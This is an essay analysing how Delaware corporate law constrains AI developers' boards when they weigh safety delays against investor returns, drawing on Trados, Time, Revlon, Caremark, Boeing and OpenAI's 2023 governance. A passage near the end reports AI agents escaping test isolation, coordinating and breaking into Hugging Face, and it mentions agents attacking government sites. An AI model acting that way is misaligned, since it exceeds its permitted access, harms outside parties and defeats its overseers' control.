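An AI company's board could not count on this defence. Trados's directors avoided liability because their conflict had cost the common holders nothing. Common stock in a developer worth $500bn is clearly valuable, so a conflicted majority that rushed out a model to suit its funds would find the decision much harder to defend. The board could reduce this risk by leaving the decision to directors without a conflict. Laster said that approval by a properly advised committee might well have brought the Trados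 sale under the business judgment rule. Since 2025 Delaware's statute has offered directors protection for this kind of approval, but if most of the board has a conflict, the committee needs at least two disinterested directors, and Trados had only one disinterested director.

### Why preferred and common holders want different risks

Laster borrowed an example from the law professors Brian Broughman and Jesse Fried. A young company owes its preferred holders the first $50m of any sale. In a year it is equally likely to be worth $90m or nothing, and a buyer offers $45m today. If the company accepts, the preferred holders take the whole $45m. If it waits, they have an even chance of getting $50m, which averages $25m, and the common holders have the same chance of getting the remaining $40m, which averages $20m. The preferred holders therefore want to sell and the common holders want to wait,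 although the average total is $45m either way.

Preferred holders want less risk than common holders do, and so would favour safety delays, when a company is worth about as much as their claim or less. When it is worth far more, they may care less about an accident than common holders do, because their claim protects them from some of the loss.

Suppose preferred holders own 30% of the $500bn developer in the invented case and can take the first $120bn of any sale. If the company were sold at its full value, they would convert to common stock and take 30%, or $150bn. If an accident cut the company's value to $200bn and it were then sold, they would keep their preferred stock and collect $120bn, a loss of $30bn. The common holders would get $80bn instead of $350bn.

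| | Share of the $20bn cost of the hold | Loss in an accident | Value of cutting the chance by two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred holders | $6bn | $30bn | $0.6bn |
| Common holders | $14bn | $270bn | $5.4bn |

The hold costs the preferred holders ten times what it saves them, and the common holders about two and a half times. If the safety staff raised their estimate of the benefit from two points to six, the hold would save the common holders $16.2bn, more than it would cost them, but the preferred holders would still lose $4.2bn. A director who thought only of her fund's preferred stock would then vote against a hold that the common holders should want.

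This difference disappears when the company lists and the preferred stock converts to common. Every holder then loses in proportion to the shares they own, so an accident that costs the company $300bn costs the former preferred holders $90bn. The fund might still want to sell sooner than other stockholders, so its partner's conflict would shrink but might not end.

### How the venture partner may vote

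If she votes for the hold, nobody can easily accuse her of favouring her fund, which would prefer an early release. A stockholder who sued over the lost $20bn would have to show that most of the directors had conflicts, that they had failed to inform themselves, or that they hadn't honestly believed the hold would help the company. If the board had heard the safety staff and recorded its business reasons, the suit would very probably fail. Her partners may be annoyed and may send someone else to the next company's board, but they can't claim that she owed them her vote.

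She can also vote against the hold. On the original figures, the stockholders are $14bn better off if the company releases the model now, and a director may act on that in good faith. Her difficulty is the fund's three-year deadline. If she had emailed her partners that the model must come out before they sold their shares, a judge could read the email as evidence that she was voting in the fund's interest. In the Trados case, the court read Gandhi's reports to Sequoia this way. She would do better to disclose the deadline and let the other directors decide.

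Despite her conflict, a judge will normally defer to the board's decision to release or delay the model under the business judgment rule if the other six directors are independent and know about her deadline. That would change if three more directors also represented funds that wanted to sell soon, because four of the seven would then have a conflict. If the directors had ignored warnings about the model, releasing it could also raise the question of whether they breached their duty of oversight.

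### What courts enforce and what directors believe

The law therefore seldom obliges a board to refuse a safety delay, but many directors may think it does. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, argues that companies tend to drop their social commitments partly because boards "think" they have a duty to maximise stockholder value. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, applies their theory to OpenAI and Anthropic. It also points out that the business judgment rule largely protects directors of an ordinary corporation who choose to consider other people's interests.

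Correcting the belief might not change many votes. Fried and Reiter cite research by Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, who argue that directors favour stockholders because investors appoint them and often pay them in ways that depend on the share price. A director with those incentives may find it convenient to say that the law leaves her no choice. The Trados directors gave a different mistaken account of their duties. Several testified that they had served all the company's "stakeholders", and Gandhi insisted that the interests of preferred and common holders did not conflict. Laster thought the directors were too experienced to have missed the conflict.

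Fear of a lawsuit can also make directors reluctant to approve a delay that a court would uphold. Delaware lets a company's charter exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty, so a director without a conflict has little reason to expect to pay damages herself. But the first Trados suit began in July 2005, and the ruling came in August 2013, after a trial with ten live witnesses and more than 650 exhibits. A director who gives more weight to those eight years than to the result may vote against a delay simply to avoid being sued. If the model then does well, stockholders have no reason to complain, so she won't learn from a court that she could have voted for the delay.

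## How directors may weigh returns now against returns later

The six-month hold in the invented case immediately costs the stockholders about $20bn, and the accident it guards against may never happen. A director who considers only the near-term share price will almost always vote against the hold. But Delaware law lets a board choose its own time frame until the company is up for sale, when the board loses most of that freedom.

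### Time's refusal of $200 a share

The leading case is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Paramount Communications, Inc. v. Time Inc.* (1989). Time published magazines and owned the cable channel HBO. Its executives had been considering a move further into entertainment since 1983, and in March 1989 its board approved a merger in which Warner's shareholders would receive Time shares. Three months later Paramount offered $175 in cash for every Time share. The shares had been trading at $126 and rose to $170 the next day.

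Time's directors thought the offer was too low. They also feared that the institutions holding much of the stock would take the cash without understanding what the Warner deal could be worth to them. Stock exchange rules gave Time's stockholders a vote on the merger, so the board changed the deal. Time would borrow between $7bn and $10bn and buy Warner outright, which needed no vote. Paramount raised its offer to $200 a share, 59% above Time's share price before the first bid, and the board refused again. Paramount and several stockholders sued.

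The court let Time go ahead. It held that managing a company includes choosing the time frame for its goals, and that directors can't hand this choice to the stockholders. Directors need not give up a carefully prepared plan for a quick profit "unless there is clearly no basis to sustain the corporate strategy". They may also conclude in good faith that the market price is wrong. The judges declined to decide for themselves whether the plan or the cash was worth more.

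A board that holds back a model gives up much less, about 4% of the company's value. It would also normally face an easier test, the business judgment rule, because it wouldn't be resisting a takeover as Time's board was. But the Delaware Supreme Court relied heavily on Time's years of planning before Paramount's bid, and on the fact that 12 of Time's 16 directors were outsiders. An AI developer's board would have a similar record of planning if it had adopted a policy on safety delays well before the launch date, and a weaker one if it wrote its long-term safety plan after a stockholder complained.

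In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Laster (2024) explained why Delaware law favours the long term. A corporation normally has no end date, and stockholders can sell their shares but can't usually ask the company for their money back. Directors should therefore aim for value over a long period. That can still mean acting quickly. For example, the directors of a company that made whips for horse-drawn buggies would have done well to sell it before cars became common. An AI developer's board could likewise decide in good faith that the company would permanently lose the market if it arrived six months late.

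Directors may also treat short-term and long-term stockholders differently. In the Airgas case, which Laster discusses, the board kept its takeover defence in place because it believed that arbitrageurs, who buy shares during a bid to make a quick gain, would accept less than the company's long-term value. The board in the invented case can similarly give little weight to the venture fund's three-year deadline.

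### When the company is for sale

The main limit on this freedom comes from a 1986 case about Revlon, the cosmetics company. Revlon's board had resisted a bid from Pantry Pride, partly by exchanging ten million of Revlon's shares for notes, a form of debt. It then agreed to sell Revlon to Forstmann Little, a private equity firm, for $57.25 a share, although Pantry Pride had said it would top any price Forstmann offered. Forstmann had promised to support the value of the notes, which had fallen.

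The Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors had breached their duty of loyalty. Once they had decided on a cash sale, they were "auctioneers" who had to get the best price for the stockholders. Laster explained that a company that plans to stay in business may help its lenders because it will want to borrow again. After a cash sale, the old stockholders gain nothing from helping the lenders.

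The same reasoning applies to safety. Suppose two buyers bid cash for the $500bn developer. One offers $510bn and plans to release the finished model at once. The other offers $500bn and promises to test it for six months first. If the developer is an ordinary corporation and both bids are equally likely to go through, its directors should take the $510bn. Their stockholders will be paid before any accident happens, so the directors can no longer rely on the commercial reasons that could have supported a delay a month earlier. The new owner still has a reason to test the model, but the directors can't give up $10bn of their stockholders' money to make sure it does.

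This duty can also apply when the buyer pays partly in shares. In 1993 Paramount's board favoured a merger with Viacom over a rival bid from QVC. The merger would have given Paramount's stockholders cash and a minority stake in a company with a controlling stockholder. In *Paramount Communications v. QVC Network*, the Delaware Supreme Court required the directors to seek the best value reasonably available, because the new controller could abandon Paramount's long-term plan and the stockholders would have no second chance to be paid for giving up control. Time's original merger was different because scattered stockholders would have owned the company both before and after it.

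Directors who are selling control can consider more than cash, including the value of any shares a bidder offers and how its plans for the business would affect the stockholders. If the cautious buyer paid in its own shares, the directors could count its lower accident risk, because their stockholders would own part of that company. The Delaware Supreme Court's test is whether the directors made a reasonable choice, even if a judge would have chosen differently.

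*Revlon Duties* (2022, updated June 2026), a guide by the law firm Faegre Drinker, still sets out these obligations for the sale or break-up of a company. Under the reasoning in the QVC case, selling a minority of the shares to many buyers in a public listing should not trigger them, but a rescue by a single investor who took most of the votes probably would. A developer that delays a model and then runs short of money may therefore have to sell control under duties that prevent its board from putting safety ahead of price.

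### The cost of waiting six months

An investor who could earn 8% a year elsewhere at similar risk would pay $100 today for $108 a year from now. That 8% is her discount rate. If a company's profits all arrive six months later than planned, its value today falls by a fraction that depends on the rate *r*:

fall in value = 1 − 1/(1 + *r*)^0.5

| Yearly discount rate | Fall in value | Cost to a $500bn developer |
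|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | 1.2% | $6bn |
| 8% | 3.8% | $19bn |
| 8.5% | 4.0% | $20bn |
| 25% | 10.6% | $53bn |

The $20bn in the invented case therefore corresponds to a discount rate of about 8.5%. The formula treats the hold as if the whole company stopped for six months and then carried on as planned. In practice the developer's older models would keep earning money, which makes the hold cheaper. But its computing bills would continue, and some customers might move to a rival and never return. If those customers were worth 3% of the company, the hold would cost another $15bn.

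The lower accident risk is worth $6bn to the stockholders. At a discount rate of 2.4%, that would just cover the cost of waiting. But to defend the hold on this ground, a board would have to believe that its stockholders could earn only 2.4% a year on other investments as risky as an AI company, which few people would find credible.

The directors could more plausibly argue, as Time's directors did, that their plan will make the company worth more. If they honestly expect the extra testing to win over cautious customers such as hospitals and banks, and so add 3% to the company's value, the stockholders gain $15bn from sales and $6bn from the lower risk. After the cost of the hold, the stockholders are $1bn better off.

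### Losses that stockholders don't bear

Without the extra sales, an accident would have to cost the company $1tn before a two-percentage-point cut in risk was worth $20bn, but the developer is worth only $500bn. Its stockholders also have limited liability, so they can lose the value of their shares but don't normally have to pay the company's debts themselves. If an accident did $3tn of damage and a court ordered the developer to pay for all of it, the stockholders would lose $500bn. Most of the remaining loss would fall on the people harmed, unless insurers or the government covered it.

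| Loss the stockholders would bear in an accident | Value to them of a two-point cut in risk | Discount rate at which a six-month hold breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| $300bn, as in the invented case | $6bn | 2.4% |
| $500bn, the whole company | $10bn | 4.1% |
| $3.3tn, everyone's losses | $66bn | 33% |

Stricter liability laws can therefore solve only part of the problem when the possible damage is much larger than the company's value. Even if an accident were certain to bankrupt the developer and the hold removed the whole 3% risk, the hold would save stockholders an expected $15bn, less than its $20bn cost.

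If the stockholders had to bear every loss, the hold would be worthwhile even at a 25% discount rate, since it would save them $66bn and cost them $53bn. On these figures, limited liability and the harm to outsiders matter more than impatience, because counting the outsiders' losses adds $60bn to the hold's benefit, while cutting the discount rate from 25% to 8% reduces its cost by $34bn.

The comparison leaves out some effects. Customers would go without a better model for six months, which is a loss to society. But rivals would gain some of the developer's lost sales, so part of the $20bn would go to their owners. Society's net gain is $46bn only if these two effects roughly cancel out.

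### Why some investors are in a hurry

An investor may want 25% a year to make up for companies that fail, rather than out of impatience. Suppose a venture fund expects half of its companies to fail and return nothing, and its backers want 8% a year over five years. The surviving companies then have to return about 24% a year, most of which makes up for the failures. That rate is reasonable for a new company that could easily collapse, but a developer already worth $500bn has survived much of that risk. If 8% was the right rate for the company, a director who used 25% simply because her fund does would overstate the cost of the hold by more than $30bn.

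The venture partner's three-year deadline is a separate problem. In theory it should not affect her vote, because whoever buys the fund's shares in three years will pay for the profits expected after that date. Distant profits can make up most of a share's price. If a company's profits grow by 4% a year for ever and investors discount them at 8%, profits more than ten years away account for about 69% of its value.

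This argument depends on the buyer knowing what the fund knows. Suppose that an accident, if the model causes one, is equally likely in each of the five years after release. A stockholder who sells after three years bears only three-fifths of the risk. A well-informed buyer would pay less for the shares because of the other two-fifths, but a buyer who hadn't heard the safety staff's doubts would not. If every stockholder sold to uninformed buyers after three years, the hold would save the sellers $3.6bn instead of $6bn, and they would still bear its full cost.

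A delay may also lower the share price by more than it lowers the company's long-term value, because investors can see the lost sales at once but may never learn that the extra testing prevented an accident. The Time decision lets directors act on a belief that the market has misjudged their company. But managers with a bad plan can make the same claim, and can dismiss fair complaints by calling stockholders short-sighted. A board has a better case if it can say in advance what the delay is meant to achieve and how it will know whether the tests worked.

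Funding dates add to the pressure to hurry. Companies that raise money in stages must keep investors willing to pay for the next round. Fried and Reiter cite work by Gad Weiss on how venture investors may use this leverage to make a company give safety a lower priority. Suppose the hold reduces the developer's value to $480bn and it needs to raise $50bn before the tests finish. If nervous investors value it at only $400bn before the new money, their $50bn buys 11.1% of the company. The company is then worth $530bn with the new money, so their stake is worth about $59bn. The existing owners lose about $9bn in addition to the $20bn cost of the delay. The developer could avoid this extra loss by raising the money before it needs it, which is one practical reason for a safety-minded company to keep plenty of cash.

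### Investors who own shares in everything

Some investors own a small part of almost every listed company. They have a reason to care about the harm an AI accident does to outsiders, because some of those outsiders are companies they own shares in, such as banks, airlines and insurers.

A fund that owns 5% of the developer and 5% of every other company would bear $1bn of the cost of the hold. The lower risk to the developer would save the fund $0.3bn, so it needs another $0.7bn to break even. The hold also saves outsiders $60bn in expected losses. If all of those losses would have fallen on companies, the fund's 5% share of the saving would be $3bn, so it comes out ahead if more than about 23% of them would have. The rest might have fallen on people's health, their homes or public budgets, which aren't part of the fund's portfolio.

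Rivals can change this result in either direction. If they gain $10bn of the developer's lost value, the fund gets 5% of that too, and it breaks even when only about 7% of outside losses fall on its companies. But Fried and Reiter expect less cautious developers to rush into profitable opportunities that a cautious one gives up. Suppose a rival's extra sales raise the chance of an equally bad accident at that rival by one percentage point. Outsiders then save only $30bn, the rival's owners lose $3bn in expected value, and the fund's threshold returns to 23%.

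### Why Meta's directors need not serve diversified investors

James McRitchie, a Meta stockholder, tried to turn this kind of reasoning into a legal duty. He argued that sensible investors diversify, so directors who serve "stockholders" must consider how their company affects those stockholders' other investments. He accused Meta's directors of seeking attention from users at the expense of users' safety and the wider economy. He pointed out that Meta spent $44bn buying back its own shares in 2021, while the board had cited $5bn of spending on safety.

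Institutional investors held 75% of Meta's publicly traded Class A stock in June 2023, and the law required many of them to diversify. Meta's directors had to own Meta shares, and those who weren't employees had to hold at least $750,000 worth. McRitchie argued that the directors' interests therefore conflicted with those of diversified investors, so the directors should have to prove that their decisions were entirely fair.

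Laster dismissed the claim in April 2024, holding that directors serve stockholders as investors in that one company. The Revlon case supported his view. Revlon had issued notes for only about 30% of the shares its stockholders offered in exchange, so many noteholders were probably still stockholders. The Delaware Supreme Court still did not let the directors favour them as noteholders. If directors can't count a stockholder's other investment in the same company, they can hardly have a duty to count her shares in other companies.

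He also doubted that McRitchie's rule would work well, because investors own different portfolios and directors would have to decide whose to protect. The law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, whose work he cites, point out that someone who owns several competitors may gain if they all produce less and charge more, although their customers lose. An investor with shares in every leading AI developer might therefore welcome slower releases even if the models were safe.

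Laster accepted that companies can profit by harming outsiders, but thought legislation was a better remedy than directors' duties. Delaware competes with other states for incorporations, and companies that disliked a strict rule could move. Its courts do forbid directors to knowingly break the law, even when the profit would exceed the fine. If a statute required six months of testing in the invented case, the board could not skip it to make the stockholders $14bn better off.

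A company can also adopt McRitchie's rule voluntarily. One of Laster's sample charter clauses would require directors to manage the business for the benefit of diversified investors. Directors of a developer with that clause could openly consider the damage an accident would likely do to other companies. Without such a clause, they can consider that damage only if it would eventually hurt their own company.

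CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) found the result unsurprising but criticised the opinion's broad wording, on the grounds that a ruling about what directors *must* do could cast doubt on what they *may* do. Jeffrey Gordon, another law professor whom Laster discusses, argues that the business judgment rule would protect directors who chose to act in diversified investors' interests.

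Diversified investors may not press for safety delays even when delays would benefit them. Fried and Reiter cite Mark Roe's 2026 argument that the political forces that blocked progressive laws in the United States also blocked stockholders' efforts to push companies in the same direction. An investment fund that campaigned for slower AI releases could meet similar opposition. At Meta, it would also need Zuckerberg's support.

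## When ignoring a safety risk breaches a director's duty

If the directors in the invented case listen to the safety staff, weigh the 3% risk and release the model anyway, the business judgment rule will usually protect them. They have much less protection if they never arranged to hear about safety, or if they learned that the company was breaking the law and let it continue. Either failure can breach the oversight duty, which lawyers call the Caremark duty after the 1996 case that first set it out.

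### How the duty developed

Caremark International, a health care company, paid about $250m in fines and reimbursements after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. Stockholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this. The two sides agreed to settle for new compliance procedures and no damages. William Allen, a Delaware judge, approved the settlement as fair because the claim was weak. The board already had a compliance programme, and nothing suggested that the directors knew about the payments. But he also wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure that information about legal compliance reaches them.

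The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50m because its staff failed to report suspicious transactions linked to a fraud. The directors won because the bank had compliance staff who reported to the board. The court said that directors can be liable if they "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignored it, including its warnings. In both situations they must have known that they weren't doing their job, which Delaware judges treat as bad faith and therefore as disloyalty to the company. *Algorithmic Oversight* (Matera, 2026) describes the whole doctrine as built around information.

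No stockholder in those two cases could show that the board lacked a reporting system. By contrast, the board of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker, had no committee for food safety, no schedule for discussing it and no rule that managers must pass on bad test results. Managers had seen warnings for years, but nothing in the minutes showed that the directors had heard about them. In 2015 listeria bacteria in the company's products killed three people, and the company recalled everything it sold and came close to bankruptcy, according to Dechert's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Caremark Claim* (2019).

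In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously revived a stockholder's suit against Blue Bell's directors that a lower court had dismissed (Atkins and Lockwood, 2019, *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*). The directors pointed out that regulators inspected the factories and that managers discussed operations with the board. The court thought this was not enough for a company that sold only ice cream. Food safety was "mission critical", so the board needed its own way of monitoring it.

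The Delaware Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to aircraft in *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The complaint alleged that before the first crash, Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and received no regular safety reports. It also alleged that the directors largely treated the first crash as a public relations problem while the planes kept flying. The judge, Morgan Zurn, let stockholders sue over both the lack of a safety oversight system and the board's failure to heed the first crash as a warning, according to The D&O Diary (2021).

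The suit settled for $237.5m, which the directors' insurers paid to Boeing. Boeing also created a board committee for aerospace safety, promised to have at least three directors with relevant expertise and separated the jobs of chief executive and board chair (Zurn 2026, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*).

### Why stockholders rarely win

An oversight claim is "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff, according to a ruling quoted in Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019). Even recklessly bad supervision isn't enough to win the claim if the directors believed they were doing their job. The stockholder must also set out specific facts that suggest bad faith before questioning any witnesses.

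A stockholder must also show that the board couldn't judge the claim fairly. In an oversight case, this usually requires at least half of the current directors (four on a board of seven) to face a substantial likelihood of liability. If four of the seven had joined between the accident and the lawsuit, the case would probably fail, however badly the old board had behaved.

Boeing's directors were sued again after a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off one of the company's planes at 15,000 feet in January 2024. Yim, Cohen and colleagues report in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* that workers had removed four bolts and never put them back. A federal audit then found 97 alleged rule breaches. Zurn dismissed the suit in August 2026. By then the board discussed safety at every meeting, and its new committee had met at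 least 23 times in two and a half years.

The stockholders filled 95 pages with reports that they said the directors had ignored. Zurn held that most of these reports described general manufacturing risks that managers were working on. For example, workers kept wrongly certifying that they had completed a production step, and the directors heard in 2023 that the company's efforts had brought no meaningful improvement. Zurn still saw no bad faith, because managers were investigating the causes and retraining staff.

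The Delaware Court of Chancery reached the opposite result in September 2025, in a case about Regions, an Alabama bank. The bank had charged customers illegal overdraft fees. Its former general counsel complained that managers wouldn't stop until they found a way to replace the revenue, and the board's audit committee received his complaint in November 2019. The bank went on charging the fees until July 2021 and eventually paid $191m. The directors argued that they had merely been slow. The court answered that delay can be intentional, and that knowingly delaying the end of an illegal practice supports an inference of bad faith.

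Yim and colleagues think directors' liability is narrower under the Boeing ruling than under the Regions one, though they accept that the facts differ. Boeing's board had spent years trying to fix its problems, while the complaint against the Regions directors alleged that they chose to protect revenue. An AI developer's board would be in the same position as the Regions directors if it knew that a model was breaking the law and kept selling the model until a replacement was ready.

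### What an AI developer's directors need to hear

*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk by May 2026. A judge would probably start by asking which risks could kill people or ruin the company, such as the listeria that nearly ruined Blue Bell. For a leading AI developer, these plausibly include agents escaping control, theft of a model, and customers using a model to attack computer networks or make weapons. Anthropic would find it hard to call such risks minor after warning investors about them in its listing document.

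The reports that Boeing's directors received after the 2022 settlement give a fair idea of what a developer's board would need:

| What Boeing's directors received | Possible equivalent at an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Notice of serious safety incidents, within 24 hours where practicable | Break-ins by agents, escapes from test environments and serious misuse by customers |
| A register of safety risks and repairs | Results of tests for dangerous abilities, and a list of unfinished safeguards |
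| Updates on a programme for staff to raise concerns | Objections from safety researchers, including those who oppose a release |
| A yearly report on legal compliance | Breaches of AI laws and of the company's own safety policy |

Managers have to pass information about safety risks on to the board. In 2023 the Court of Chancery refused to dismiss an oversight claim against the McDonald's executive who ran human resources, according to a Debevoise & Plimpton note on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. An AI company's head of safety who knowingly kept alarming test results from the board could face a similar claim.

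### The Hugging Face breach as a warning

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and about 700 had joined the attack.

Under the test in Zurn's 2026 ruling, a warning counts against directors if it reached them, showed that the company was breaking the law or heading for serious harm, and resembled the harm that followed. OpenAI's directors almost certainly knew about the breach, since the company published its own report on it. Whether OpenAI broke the law is less clear, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to break into someone else's computer intentionally, and courts have not settled how that applies to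 a developer whose agents do it unasked. But the breach was serious enough to show that a worse one could follow.

To hold the directors responsible for the July breach, a stockholder would need to find earlier warnings or show that the board had no reporting system. The breach matters more as a warning by which to judge what the directors did next, as the first 737 MAX crash was for Boeing's board. If they had let the same tests continue without new safeguards and the agents had broken into a hospital in August, a stockholder would have had a strong case. The July breach would be much weaker evidence in a suit about a chatbot that encouraged a teenager to harm himself, because the two failures have little in common.

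OpenAI paused some of its training after the breach, and that response makes bad faith difficult to prove even if the new safeguards later fail. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports the plaintiffs' claim that other agents have attacked government websites. A stockholder's lawyer would want to know whether any of the alleged attacks came after the directors had heard about the Hugging Face breach, and what the directors had ordered in the meantime.

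### Lawful but dangerous releases

If releasing the model in the invented case would break no law, the oversight duty may not help a stockholder much. Zurn distinguished legal compliance, which is mandatory, from business risk, where directors have wide discretion. She cited a 2022 ruling in which another judge noted that no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, though he could imagine an extreme case that would. The *Marchand* and 737 MAX rulings don't settle the question, because food and aircraft makers work under detailed safety laws.

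Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* takes a wider view of the duty. It argues that because monitoring is expensive, a developer that builds self-improving AI without adequate monitoring has deliberately chosen to save money, and that this makes bad faith easier to show than if the developer had simply been careless. This argument probably goes too far. Boards routinely decide how much to spend on preventing harm, and judges usually defer to them. A stockholder would also need evidence that the directors themselves thought the monitoring was inadequate, or that they had made sure nobody would tell them so.

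Public statements by executives don't easily fill that gap. Dario Amodei suggested in 2025 that AI development had a 25% chance of leading to disaster, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. That shows he knew of a general danger, but under Zurn's approach such knowledge doesn't count as a warning of any particular accident.

New laws are making more dangerous conduct illegal. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If the framework in the invented case promised six months of testing, skipping the tests could be illegal. Montagnani and Passador (2026) argue in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act* that the European Union's AI Act, though it doesn't regulate boards directly, creates expectations about oversight, record-keeping and advance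 risk assessment that weaken the usual reasons for deferring to directors.

Deliberately breaking the law can breach a director's duty even when the company's reporting system works. In an October 2026 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Robert Rhee distinguishes this form of bad faith from a failure of oversight. His example is Massey Energy, a coal company whose stockholders accused its chief executive of knowingly breaking mine safety laws to cut costs.

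### Waivers, records and insurance

If a company's charter waives directors' liability for carelessness, stockholders can still bring an oversight claim, but they can't bring a claim for carelessness, which would be easier to prove. Directors who take a warning seriously but handle it very badly will therefore usually owe no damages.

Delaware's 2025 limits on access to company records make oversight claims harder to bring, because stockholders usually base their complaints on records they obtain before suing. They can now expect little beyond formal documents such as minutes and board papers. At an AI developer, a researcher may give the most specific warning in a chat message that never reaches the board papers. A stockholder would struggle to prove that the warning existed, let alone that the directors knew about it. Minutes that showed a year of meetings without any discussion of safety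 could still support her claim, as they did for the stockholder in the Blue Bell case.

Directors rarely pay these settlements themselves. Delaware doesn't let a company reimburse its directors for damages they owe it, so they rely on insurance. An insurer can ask how the board monitors safety and charge more if it dislikes the answer. But insurance covers only a small part of a very large loss. The $237.5m that Boeing received was about a tenth of what it agreed to pay to resolve the criminal case over the 737 MAX. No policy would come close to covering the $300bn that an accident costs the company in the invented case.

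Few oversight claims reach trial. An $8bn suit against Meta's directors and officers did in July 2025, and Yehonatan Shiman wrote on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that it was perhaps the first oversight case against a public company's director to be tried in Delaware. The defendants settled the day after the trial began.

### Lawsuits against the companies

Investors can also sue over what a company told them. In the door plug case, a federal court refused in December 2024 to dismiss claims that Boeing's directors had misled investors about safety, although Zurn later rejected the oversight claim. A listed AI developer therefore risks being sued if it praises its safeguards in public while its board hears that they don't work. Even a warning can mislead investors if it describes something that has already happened as a mere possibility.

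The closest thing to an AI oversight suit so far concerns Alphabet. *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that a stockholder sued in a California federal court in November 2026. The complaint accuses the directors of ignoring signs that Google was unlawfully training models on creative works, images and recordings of people's voices. The case concerns copyright and privacy law, so it won't test whether directors must prevent lawful but dangerous releases.

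A group of states sued Meta, accusing it of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children and hiding the risks. Meta denied the accusations but settled in August 2026, during the second week of a trial. News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) gives the maximum as $17.1bn, while Meta put the total at about $18bn. According to de Andres and Alacaci (2026), in *Meta agrees to pay up to $18B*, $5.3bn of Meta's figure depends on TikTok and YouTube accepting similar measures and payments, and the deal needed a judge's approval.

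Meta must also accept an independent auditor who can speak directly to the states' attorneys general, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). Some restrictions tighten if rivals adopt them too. For example, the default daily limit for users under 18 would fall from two hours to one. This reduces the competitive disadvantage of acting first, which AI developers also face when considering a safety delay.

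AI developers that try to solve that problem among themselves may face a different kind of lawsuit. According to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division in September 2026, claiming that the companies' leaders had illegally agreed to slow AI development. The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down on its own. A board that wants a joint delay should therefore take legal advice before its chief executive discusses it with a rival.

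Other plaintiffs want the courts to impose delays. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and later asked the judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. In November several non-profit groups asked a California court to block further development of the most advanced models at five companies. Hindustan Times reports that eight states are seeking penalties from OpenAI and limits on self-improving models. If a judge granted such an order, a release that had been a business decision could become unlawful, and directors who ignored the order would clearly breach their duty.

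### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. OpenAI already had a Safety and Security Committee. The accord is not legally enforceable, so ignoring it would not by itself break the law.

A committee that meets regularly and reads an auditor's reports would give directors much of what Blue Bell's board lacked, and in an oversight suit they could use its minutes to show that they had tried to monitor safety. But if the auditor told the committee that the company was breaking a particular law, the directors could no longer say that they hadn't known.

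## A board that put its mission before investors: OpenAI in November 2023

Unlike the directors of Trados, Time and Boeing, who served stockholders, OpenAI's directors in 2023 served a charity, so they could dismiss a successful chief executive without considering the cost to investors. They dismissed Sam Altman on a Friday, but by the next Wednesday he had his job back and most of the directors who had voted against him had agreed to leave.

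### The 2019 structure

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI for humanity's benefit without needing to earn a return. The directors chose their own successors. Donations paid for the work at first, including $38m from Musk, who left the board in 2018. But the directors came to think that donations would never be enough.

In 2019 OpenAI moved its business and staff into a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money, starting with $1bn from Microsoft. Microsoft eventually held 49% of the subsidiary and committed up to $13bn, according to Fried and Reiter. The nonprofit, the staff and other investors, including several venture funds, held the rest. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and no investor had a seat on it.

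Investors also accepted a cap on their profits of at most 100 times the sum invested, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. A cap that high would seldom have changed what an investor wanted from the company in a given year. The terms were stricter for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains that investors would get nothing from AGI licences.

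OpenAI warned every investor in writing that they could lose all their money, and advised them to see the investment "in the spirit of a donation". The notice also put the company's duty to its mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit.

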